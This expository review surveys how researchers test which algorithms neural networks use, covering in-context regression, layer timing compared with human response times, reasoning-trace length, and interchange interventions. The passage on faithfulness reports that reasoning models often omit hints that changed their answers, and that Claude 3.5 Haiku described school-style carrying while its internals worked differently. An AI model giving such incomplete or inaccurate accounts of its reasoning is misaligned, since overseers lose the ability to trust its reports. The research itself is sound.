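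- Newton's iteration repeatedly improves an estimate *M* of *S*⁻¹: *M*ₖ₊₁ = 2*M*ₖ − *M*ₖ*SM*ₖ. The weights are then *M*ₖ*X*ᵀ**y**.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights: **w** = (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ**y**, where *I* is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the result is almost the least-squares solution. A network could compute it by adding one example at a time, so the number of steps would depend on the number of examples.

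The speed of gradient descent depends heavily on the *condition number* κ, which is the largest eigenvalue of *S* divided by the smallest. κ is high when the examples determine some combinations of the weights much more precisely than others. To reduce the error to ε, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε), while Newton's iteration needs about log κ + log log(1/ε).

If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and η is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, each step multiplies the error in the slowest direction by 1 − 1/κ. Newton's iteration can start from *M*₀ = η*I*, which leaves a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the error, and each step then squares the remaining fraction. The table shows how many steps each method needs to reduce the error to a thousandth.

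| Condition number | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 7 |
| 100 | 688 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6,905 | 13 |

With these starting points, *k* steps of Newton's iteration give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent. A prediction that matches 10 steps of Newton's iteration therefore matches 1,024 steps of gradient descent equally well. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure how much progress the network makes from one layer to the next.

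### What the layers showed

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers of different depths on prompts with too few examples to determine the regression weights, where the candidate algorithms still give different answers. A one-layer transformer came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Transformers with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Because the transformers of different depths were trained separately, these results don't show that a deep network goes through gradient descent and ridge regression before reaching least squares.

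They also probed the layers of a trained network and could read *X*ᵀ**y** from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. All three candidate algorithms use *X*ᵀ**y** to find the weights, so this order is expected and doesn't favor any of them. Nonlinear probes read both quantities better than linear ones did, so linear probes alone could have been misleading about when the network computed them.

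Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, followed the predictions through a 12-layer transformer. For each layer, they trained a new final readout and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then found how many steps of Newton's iteration, and how many of gradient descent, produced errors most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added about three steps of Newton's iteration. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

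Fu and colleagues also tested data with a condition number of 100. The transformer performed about as well as 21 steps of Newton's iteration, the same number as with well-conditioned data, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do as well. Both counts are higher than in the table, partly because a random sample of examples usually has a higher condition number than the distribution it comes from. The result is strong evidence that the transformer does not run ordinary gradient descent with a few steps per layer.

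The match with the layers is much weaker evidence for Newton's iteration in particular, because another fast method, BFGS, also advanced in step with the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claimed only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that takes the curvature of the error into account. They also mention later work on a variant of gradient descent that converges at similar rates by approximating the inverse implicitly.

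Even a perfect match in speed does not show whether a layer performs several small steps or one large one. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that raise the remaining error to the *n*th power at each step. Newton's iteration is the case *n* = 2, so three of its steps raise the error to the eighth power, as does one step of the method with *n* = 8. The results of Fu and colleagues therefore fit three Newton steps per layer about as well as one step of the *n* = 8 method.

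In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) concluded that standard transformers do not use gradient descent or any other standard numerical algorithm for this task. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers. At first, extra layers improved precision faster than extra steps of gradient descent would, as Fu and colleagues had found. But going from 32 to 64 layers made little difference, and the squared error was still almost a million times higher than gradient descent can achieve.

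They also tested a 12-layer transformer on outputs about ten times as large as those in training. Gradient descent and Newton's iteration would produce weights ten times as large, so their squared error would grow by a factor of 100. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 100 million. This is a good diagnostic test, although the unusual inputs might have triggered a different procedure from the one it uses in training.

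The two sets of results are compatible if the transformer uses a fast approximation that works well only on problems like those in training. Fu and colleagues suspected that following an algorithm precisely matters little in the last layers, because the error is already so small. Liu and colleagues identify standard attention's difficulty with precise multiplication as another likely cause. They proved that one layer with a single attention head cannot even square its inputs exactly.

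Simpler networks allow firmer conclusions. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) studied transformers without the softmax in attention, which learned to fill in the missing part of a matrix. They worked out the update rule algebraically from the trained networks and found the same rule in three different settings. They also proved that the rule converges at a second-order rate when the network can see all the data. They therefore identified the algorithm from the computation itself and derived its speed from the algorithm. But separate training runs may not always produce the same method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that one of its small transformers may have lacked a division step that others seemed to use.

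### Comparing layers with human response times

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested 20 models in six domains, including capital cities, animal categories, logical arguments and recognizing objects in distorted images. Some items had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. For these items, they measured the first layer from which the correct answer stayed at least as probable as the tempting one. (Their printed formula takes the largest such layer, which would always be the last, but their description in words calls for the smallest.) If a model never favored the correct answer, they used the number of its last layer, so the measure doesn't fully separate slow processing from failure.

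The correct answer generally became the more probable one at a later layer when there was a tempting alternative. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized language model, the tempting city was more probable than the real capital in the middle layers but less probable in later ones. Hu and colleagues then used the models to predict people's accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements. Measures of how the answer developed through the layers often improved on predictions from the final layer alone. But many of these measures explained almost none of the variation in a particular human measure, and larger models did not always predict people better.

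The correlation is much stronger in Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. People saw two images of the same object from different angles and one of another object, and had to pick the odd one out. The researchers showed the same images to VGGT, a network that predicts depth and camera positions. They found the solution layer by checking which image was least similar to the others after each of the network's 24 layers. When the solution layer was later, people responded more slowly, by about 31 ms per layer, and the correlation was 0.80.

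This correlation is between group averages, apparently only 19 of them. Averaging removes most of the variation between trials, which can make a weak relationship look strong. When Bonnen and colleagues controlled for the network's confidence, the correlation was 0.16, so the solution layer explained about 2.5% of the remaining variation. A correlation that weak would not be statistically significant among 19 averages, so the researchers must have calculated it from individual trials. The drop from 0.80 to 0.16 therefore reflects both the control for confidence and the use of individual trials.

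Even a high correlation would not show that people and networks use the same algorithm. One child might add by counting on from the larger number, which takes as many steps as the smaller number. Another might count out both numbers from zero, which takes as many steps as their total. Over the 100 sums of two digits from 0 to 9, these step counts have a correlation of 0.86, because both methods take longer when the numbers are large.

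The correlation for VGGT may also reflect shared difficulty rather than a shared algorithm, as Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge. Two views of an object from very different angles are hard to match by almost any method. People move their eyes back and forth between the images, while VGGT processes them in one pass.

In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained a network that can rely on later processing steps for some images than for others. It relied on later steps when part of an image was hidden, and its processing time partly tracked human response times even after the researchers controlled for image difficulty. This is better evidence of a similarity in timing, because the network can vary its processing time. But two different procedures can take longer on the same images for reasons that the difficulty score misses.

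The effect on reading times is even smaller. Riccio and Maturo measured *resolution depth*, the average depth at which a word's log probability changes, weighted by the size of each change. They compared ten language models with eight collections of human reading times, covering 81,957 words. Among words that were equally predictable from the models' final output, people read those that resolved later slightly more slowly. Adding resolution depth improved predictions of reading times by only about 2% as much as predictability did, and the improvement varied considerably between collections. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the effect, and untrained networks didn't show it. The layer where the top-ranked word settled, which corresponds to the solution layer, did not improve the predictions.

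Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for the effect. Words that resolve late may need more computation in both people and models, or the intermediate layers may help estimate how predictable a word is to a human reader. In the second case, the effect would not be evidence about processing time. They propose separating these explanations with experiments that vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping the word's final probability fixed.

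Measures other than depth can also predict reading times. Mamba is a type of language model that updates a running state as it reads, and an internal value called the timestep helps control each update. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports that this value predicts human reading times beyond what the usual measures explain. The timestep is not a count of processing steps, so a model's measure can correlate with human reading times without being a duration.

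A more informative test would use a pattern that the candidate algorithms predict differently. Some candidates for tracking reorderings, for example, predict how the longest series a network can solve should grow with its depth. Researchers could also apply Townsend's design to solution layers. A question such as "Is the capital of Illinois north of the capital of New York?" involves two facts, and researchers can make either one easier by substituting a state whose capital is also its largest city. The delays from two hard states should add up if the network recalls the capitals one after the other, but a second hard state should add little or no delay if it recalls them in parallel. Both procedures predict a later solution layer for harder questions, so a correlation with human response times could not distinguish them.

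## Written reasoning as evidence: its length and what it says

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train these *reasoning models* partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and usually doesn't directly reward or penalize the text before them. Researchers call that text a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace. They can use its length as they would a person's response time, or its content as they would a person's account of how she did a sum. One can be reliable when the other isn't. A trace full of false statements might still get longer with every step a problem needs, and an accurate trace might be long only because it repeats itself.

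### Token counts and response times

Each new token in a reasoning trace allows another pass through the network's layers, and that pass can draw on everything written so far. A longer trace therefore means more sequential computation, whatever its content.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of these traces with human response times. Its main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, people and the model solved seven types of problem. Both spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on puzzles in which the solver works out how a colored grid changes, then applies the same change to a new grid.

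Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report the two main results. The correlation between token counts and response times averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across types. The 0.97 is more striking but less informative, because it comes from only seven averages, and almost any system that can do both tasks would need more work for a grid puzzle than for a short sum. The 0.57 comes from comparing problems of the same type, which differ less in difficulty.

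Three groups of critics replied in 2026. Vankov and colleagues objected that a correlation doesn't show what the tokens contribute. They changed the reasoning effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote a long trace for 2 + 2. They concluded that it may have learned how much text usually goes with each kind of problem, instead of adjusting its work to each particular problem. De Varda and colleagues answered that traces are linked to accuracy and get longer with the same kinds of difficulty that slow people down. They saw the 2 + 2 example as an effect at the very bottom of the difficulty scale.

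Y. Hu objected that a reasoning trace may not faithfully describe the model's computation, since its tokens may only help the model produce better tokens later. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can track how much thinking a problem takes even if the trace is not faithful. This is a fair defense of length as a measure, but it means they can't use what the trace says to support that measure.

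Dujmović argued that two systems can behave in correlated ways and still have different mechanisms, just as birds and cars both take longer to cover longer distances. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is still worth explaining, but they treated it as a matter of how a rational system would divide its effort, not of which algorithm it uses. The two sides hardly disagree about the algorithm, since neither takes the correlation to show which one a model uses.

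### Changing the effort and the task

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between token counts and human times depends on how much a model writes. They ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort on six tasks. Token counts correlated with human times in every combination of model, effort and task, at 0.24 to 0.91, and the average correlation was almost identical at all three effort levels. Their statistical test slightly favoured no effect of effort but was inconclusive because it had only 12 pairs to compare.

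On arithmetic, the traces were about equally long at the low and high effort settings, so the correlation with human times could hardly have changed. Hu and Wang suggest that the effort setting only caps trace length, and that the model learned in training how to divide tokens among problems.

They also compared easier and harder arithmetic problems in four ways, which were addition or subtraction, carrying or no carrying, two numbers or three, and one digit or two. With two models, problems in numerals or words, and three effort settings, this gave 48 comparisons. Harder problems produced longer traces in 47 of them. Because the three settings gave nearly the same traces, the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 tests. Problems with more digits or more numbers also take more text to copy out, so the comparisons for carrying and subtraction are more useful. People were reliably slower with carries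 when the problem was in numerals, but not when it was in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same difference.

This result is evidence against the idea that the model writes a fixed amount of text for each type of problem. It fits a model that writes out the school method, with an extra line for each carry, but it doesn't rule out a model that has learned to check its work more when it sees large digits.

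Some evidence suggests that the match with people depends on training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on *distillation*, in which smaller models learn to imitate a reasoning model's traces. The smaller models wrote similar-looking reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

In logic problems, a model could learn which forms are hard and write more for those. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out by using short stories with a missing middle, where the form of the question doesn't show how hard it is. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The solver chooses between two explanations, and the correct one is that Alec's phone rang during the performance.

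Arthur timed 120 people on 160 such items and compared their times with the token counts of seven reasoning models. Longer items took people longer to read (the correlation was 0.67), so Arthur removed the effect of length first. The remaining correlations between times and token counts ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20. The gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance.

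The same items were also difficult for both people and models. People were right 82.5% of the time on items DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. This shared difficulty can explain correlated durations even if people and models share no procedure, much as it can for solution layers.

The token count of a single trace is a noisy measurement, like a single response time from one person. When Arthur randomly sampled 25 runs from gpt-oss-20b and averaged their token counts, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Studies that use token counts to compare algorithms should therefore average over repeated runs.

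### When two algorithms predict different lengths

None of these experiments compared two candidate algorithms to find where their token counts would differ. Such a test is easy to construct. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of *k* cups and then makes *N* swaps. The model gets the list of swaps and the ball's final position, and has to work out where the ball started. At least three procedures give the right answer.

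- **Working backward.** The model starts from the final cup, undoes one swap at a time and writes down the ball's position each time. This takes *N* entries.
- **Trying each cup.** The model assumes that the ball started under the first cup, follows it through all the swaps, and moves on to the next cup if it ends in the wrong place. If all starting cups are equally likely, this takes *N*(*k* + 1)/2 entries on average.
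- **Tracking every cup.** The model gives each cup a label and writes down the position of every label after each swap. This takes *kN* entries.

| Cups | Swaps | Working backward | Trying each cup | Tracking every cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

Doubling the number of swaps doubles the length of the trace under all three procedures, and people would presumably take longer too. A set of problems that varied only in the number of swaps could therefore produce a high correlation between trace length and human times whichever procedure the model used. Going from three cups to nine is much more informative, because the trace should stay the same length if the model works backward and become 2.5 or 3 times as long under the other procedures.

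Those last two ratios are close, but varying the ball's starting position distinguishes the two methods. With nine cups and ten swaps, a model that tries the cups in order needs 10 entries if the ball started under the first cup and 90 if it started under the last, while a model that tracks every cup always needs 90. Sternberg used the same reasoning to tell whether a memory search stops when it finds a match.

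The ratios matter more than the totals, because models use different numbers of tokens per entry. A model might also work through several swaps in its activations before writing the next entry, which would shorten the trace. A count too low for every candidate algorithm would suggest this.

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, collected the kind of data such a test needs, though for a different purpose. They used ten tasks, including following objects through a series of swaps, and described each as a machine that moves between a limited number of states, which let them vary the number of moves separately from the number of states. For each model and task, they found the trace length at which answers were most often right. Averaged over 11 models, this length had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves and 0.23 with the number of states.

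If the models had gone through all the possible states one by one, the best length should also have grown with the number of states. The averages therefore favor procedures that follow a single state through the moves, but individual models differed widely. The correlation between the best length and the number of states was 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B and −0.88 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To find out what one model does, a researcher has to examine that model on one task at a time.

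In an experiment on content moderation, trace length is more direct evidence of which strategy was used. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models to choose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied in the slur they contained and in other features, such as the topic, the replies and the number of likes. A person or model that compares the slurs first, and considers the other features only if the slurs don't settle the matter, should deliberate longer when both posts contain the same slur. One that always weighs every feature and then stops should take equally long whether or not the slurs match.

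People took 31% longer when the slurs were the same, and the models' traces were between 51% and 306% longer. Reasoning summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also mentioned replies and likes more often in those cases. Both results fit a strategy of comparing slurs first. But people and models also slowed down when the slurs were different but about equally offensive. A procedure that weighs everything until one post is clearly ahead would also produce this gradual pattern. Davidson's experiment is stronger evidence against a fixed-length weighing procedure than for comparing slurs first.

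### Other things that make a trace longer

A reasoning trace can get longer because the procedure needs more steps, or because the model repeats itself, checks its work or fails to stop. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (*Performative Thinking?*, 2025) studied a case where they knew the right number of steps. They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. Each record had one entry per operation, so its length was proportional to the work A* had done.

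On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces were roughly as long as those of A*. On mazes from some other generators, the length of its traces had no clear relation to the length of A*'s. On grids without walls, where the search should be easy, only 5 of 100 answers were correct, and some traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflected how close a maze was to the training data rather than how much work it required. The results on open grids support a narrower conclusion, because the model nearly always fails on them and so is no longer running a working search whose steps could be counted. Still, the experiment shows that a trace can look like the record of a particular algorithm even though its length stops matching the algorithm's number of steps once the problems change.

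Trace length also depends on when a system gives up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed data from de Varda and colleagues and from the original human experiments. Colored-grid puzzles that took people longer also led to longer model traces. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The models' failed traces also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces did, even at the same length.

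This comparison between attempts has a weakness: each model tried each puzzle only once, so the difference comes from comparing different models. On a set of relational reasoning problems, the pattern also depended on how Wang analyzed the results. But the grid puzzles show that a positive correlation across problems can hide opposite stopping behavior.

To tell algorithms apart, it would be better to compare traces that end in correct answers, and to count relevant entries, such as positions of the ball, instead of all tokens. Another check is whether the trace for two unrelated problems, solved one after the other, is about as long as the two separate traces combined. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes researchers who trained models to make their thinking times add up in this way, which suggests that developers can't assume models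 have this property.

### What people can report about their thinking

Psychologists have debated for decades whether people's descriptions of their own thinking are evidence of how they think. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. They said they chose based on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

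Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they made a decision usually offer a plausible theory. An outsider with the same theory would give the same explanation, so the person's account is no better evidence than the outsider's.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, such as the intermediate results of a calculation. Someone who thinks aloud while adding 7 + 5 and says "8, 9, 10, 11, 12" is probably counting. Answers to questions such as "Why did you choose that one?" are less reliable, because people are asked after the event and have to infer the reason. People also can't report steps that have become automatic, because those steps no longer produce anything for them to notice.

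The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. The shoppers had to name a cause, and the effect of position could be seen only by comparing many shoppers. Reports of intermediate values avoid both problems, and researchers can check them against other evidence. If someone says she adds by counting on, her response times should rise with the number of counts. Reports can also reveal strategies that can't be inferred from scores. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, a 2023 study of how people interpret messages, warns that high scores may not come from the assumed reasoning and recommends asking participants how they reached their answers.

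An unreliable report of reasoning is weak evidence of the algorithm behind an answer, whether a person or a language model produces it. *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense* (Jessica, 2026) describes the argument people sometimes make that it is unfair to demand complete faithfulness from a model, since people can't fully report their own reasoning either. That may matter for deciding whether a model "reasons", but it is of little help in identifying its algorithm. Ericsson and Simon could say when to trust a person's report because they had a theory of human attention and memory. Researchers have to work out separate conditions for trusting a language model's report.

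### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compared a model's account of its procedure with what they found inside it. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it answered 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They traced which internal features contributed to the answer and suppressed some of them to check their influence.

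The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

The two accounts predict different mistakes. Forgetting to carry gives 85, which is ten too low, and can't happen on 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. With two paths, the answer could be ten too high or too low, depending on the estimate. An estimate of 101 would lead to 105, and one of 89 would lead to 85. Errors of ten could also occur on 31 + 54 if the estimate were 91 instead of 85. A researcher without access to the internals could therefore collect evidence against the model's explanation if the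 model made enough mistakes.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training produced whatever internal process predicted sums well, while the model learned to explain addition the way people do in text. If so, its explanation resembles those Nisbett and Wilson described, a plausible theory from someone familiar with how such things usually work. The model also wrote nothing down before it answered, so it had no record of intermediate values to consult.

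The same words could be accurate if the model does the carrying in its text. If it first writes that 6 + 9 is 15, then writes the carry, and then uses both to produce 95, it has carried the one, and its internal process only has to supply each small step. Researchers would still need to look inside the model to learn how it got 15 from 6 + 9.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

To test whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach an answer, a researcher can change the reasoning and let the model continue. For example, the researcher might change "carry the 1" to "carry the 2" in the trace for 36 + 59. If the model uses the written carry, the tens add up to 10 and it should answer 105. This applies the logic of an interchange intervention to text. An answer of 95 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the carry or noticed the mistake and corrected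 it. Using a trace with no visible mistake, such as a correct one from a similar problem, makes a correction easier to recognize, but the model may still make one.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments in which the content of models' written reasoning mattered less than one might expect. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. Removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones without reducing performance on a formal reasoning task. A 2024 study from New York University showed that strings of dots could replace written reasoning on some tasks.

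The dots are the clearest case of reasoning text that isn't evidence. They give the model extra passes through its layers, so it can compute more before it answers, but they don't show a reader what it computes. The removed steps are a weaker reason to doubt a trace, because many may have been second checks of a result the model had already written, and the remaining half could still describe its procedure accurately. Researchers who want to use a trace as evidence therefore have to test the steps that distinguish their candidate algorithms, which for the cups are the written positions of the ball.

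A reasoning trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favored a certain option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model usually gave other reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

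People disagree about how much these omissions matter. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post, argues that such tests reject only the extreme view that the answer depends on nothing except the written reasoning. Human explanations don't meet that standard either. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones, since a short text can't include everything that happens in a network. In some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Models given more room to write, or more attempts, were also much more likely to mention the hint.

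A trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It may still contain steps that the model relies on, and those steps are evidence about part of the model's procedure. But if the candidate algorithms differ in the part that the trace omits, the trace can't show which one the model uses. For example, a model might write out a full calculation but take its final answer from the hint.

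Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. Outside researchers get summaries, as Davidson did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a summary may make a disorderly search look like a tidy argument. Most tests that edit reasoning therefore use open models, and the results may not hold for the strongest models.

If someone edits an intermediate value in a network's written reasoning and the answer changes as a particular algorithm predicts, that is evidence that the network uses that algorithm, but only for the steps in the text. An explanation given after the answer can't have contributed to that answer, so it is credible only if it matches evidence from the network's errors, timing or internals.

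### Testing a model's account of itself

To test a model's self-reports, researchers need to know independently how it makes decisions, and one way is to train it to decide in a known way. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options, such as apartments, using randomly selected weights for the options' features. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When the researchers later asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers tracked the weights that guided their choices. Further training in giving such reports made the reports more accurate, including for decisions that were not part of that training.

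This is good evidence that a model can describe something it learned without being told. But the weights describe the mapping from options to choices, and several algorithms could carry out that mapping. A model could add up the weighted features of each apartment and compare the totals, or compare the apartments one feature at a time and add up the weighted differences. Both use the same weights, so accurate reports of the weights would not show which one the model follows.

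A model's report about itself can also be correct without special access, since the model might predict its own behavior from knowing how language models tend to behave. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing models with one another. If a model has special access to its own knowledge of grammar, its answers to questions about sentences should match its own word probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers found no such advantage.

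Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a model's access to its internal states more directly. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a chosen concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time under the most favorable conditions. Since the prompt did not mention the concept, general knowledge about language models can't explain these successes. But naming one concept is far easier than describing a sequence of steps.

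The most relevant approach trains models on facts about their own computations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers used established methods to find out what a model's internal features represented, which parts of the input affected its answers, and how its output changed when they replaced some of its activations. They then trained models to predict these results in words. The models could do this to some extent for new cases, and a model generally explained itself better than another model could, even when the other model was more capable.

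A model with this training might predict that replacing a certain activation would change the tens digit of its answer. This prediction distinguishes carrying from estimating, and researchers can check it by making the replacement.

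## Predictions about internals, tested by intervention

To predict the effect of replacing an activation inside a network, a researcher must write the candidate algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. "Add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" has one intermediate variable, *s* = *a* + *b*, and its answer is *s* + *c*. The researcher must also say where the network should hold *s*, for example in the residual stream at the second number after layer 6. The algorithm then predicts the answer for any value of *s* the researcher puts there, because the last step uses only *s* and *c*.

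### The test of causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned interchange interventions into a general test. The network runs on one input, the *base*, and the copied activations come from another, the *source*. The researcher makes the matching replacement in the algorithm, giving *s* the value it would have for the source. If *N* is the network's output and *A* is the algorithm's, the test requires

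*A*(base, with *s* from source) = *N*(base, with the chosen place from source)

for every pair of inputs. An algorithm that passes for all its variables is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler description that still gets the network's causes and effects right.

Three numbers from 0 to 9 make 1,000 possible inputs, and every correct procedure gives the same answer to each. Those inputs form a million pairs of base and source, and the procedures give different answers for most of these pairs.

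Suppose the base is (1, 1, 5) and the source is (2, 3, 4). Without replacement, the network outputs 7. If the chosen place holds *a* + *b*, replacing its value with the one from the source changes the output to 5 + 5 = 10. In a candidate algorithm that adds *b* and *c* first, replacing that sum gives 1 + 7 = 8. The table gives the predictions for this pair and a second one.

| What the network uses from the chosen place | Source (2, 3, 4), base (1, 1, 5) | Source (2, 3, 5), base (1, 1, 1) |
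|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 3 |
| *a* | 8 | 4 |
| *b* | 9 | 5 |
| *c* | 6 | 7 |
| *a* + *b* | 10 | 6 |
| *a* + *c* | 7 | 8 |
| *b* + *c* | 8 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 9 | 10 |

In the first pair, an answer of 10 clearly indicates *a* + *b*, but an 8 could come from *b* + *c* or from *a* alone, and a 7 could mean that the network doesn't use that place at all. The second pair separates all eight possibilities because its numbers differ by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of these has a different total. Pairs for an intervention therefore need to be chosen as carefully as diagnostic items. Geiger and colleagues concentrated on pairs for which the replacement should change the answer.

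Real networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that this is ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. A wrong candidate can score above zero by coincidence. If a place holds some other quantity from the table, the *a* + *b* candidate still matches on about 6% to 10% of random pairs.

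A variable may also be spread over many neurons that carry other variables. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example in which two neurons hold two variables along axes rotated 20 degrees from the neurons' own. Copying one neuron's value would disturb both variables, while copying the value along a rotated axis replaces only one. *Distributed alignment search* finds such axes by adjusting a rotation until the replacements have the effects that the candidate algorithm predicts. This search helps the candidate pass the test, and some proofs show that sufficiently flexible mappings make the test too easy.

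### A sum that the network holds but doesn't use

Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network by hand to show a limitation of probes. It has three internal units, which compute *a* + *b*, *a* + *b* + *c*, and *c*. The output copies the second unit and doesn't depend on the other two. A probe on the first unit recovers *a* + *b* perfectly, even though the network adds all three numbers at once. The next table compares this network with one that does add *a* and *b* first, using the second pair from above.

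| Evidence | Adds *a* and *b* first | Adds all three at once, with an unused *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to ordinary sums | All correct | All correct |
| Probe for *a* + *b* | Perfect | Perfect |
| Answer after replacing *a* + *b* | 6 | 3 |

The same problem came up in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences relate, using sentences with words like "every", "some" and "not". BERT reached 88% on a hard test, while an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46%. Their candidate algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step, following the grammar. One of its variables is the relation between the two object phrases without their quantifiers. For "some bread" and "no bread", that is the relation between "bread" and "bread".

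Probes could read this relation at almost every location the researchers tested, but replacements had the predicted effect at only a few, and worked best at one token after layer 4. The researchers tried replacements on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, then searched for the largest group within which every replacement worked in both directions. For most of the candidate algorithm's variables, this group was a sizable share of the examples in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM. This supports the candidate for part of BERT's behavior, but leaves open what BERT does with the remaining examples.

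Some methods measure only how much part of a network contributes to the output, which is less informative than replacing that part's value. In another handmade network, one unit adds the first two of four numbers and another adds the last two. For 3, 4, 5 and 2, each unit has the value 7 and contributes equally to the total of 14, so a contribution score can't distinguish them. Replacing either unit's value with its value from a run on other numbers shows which two numbers it adds.

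### Which two numbers GPT-2 adds first

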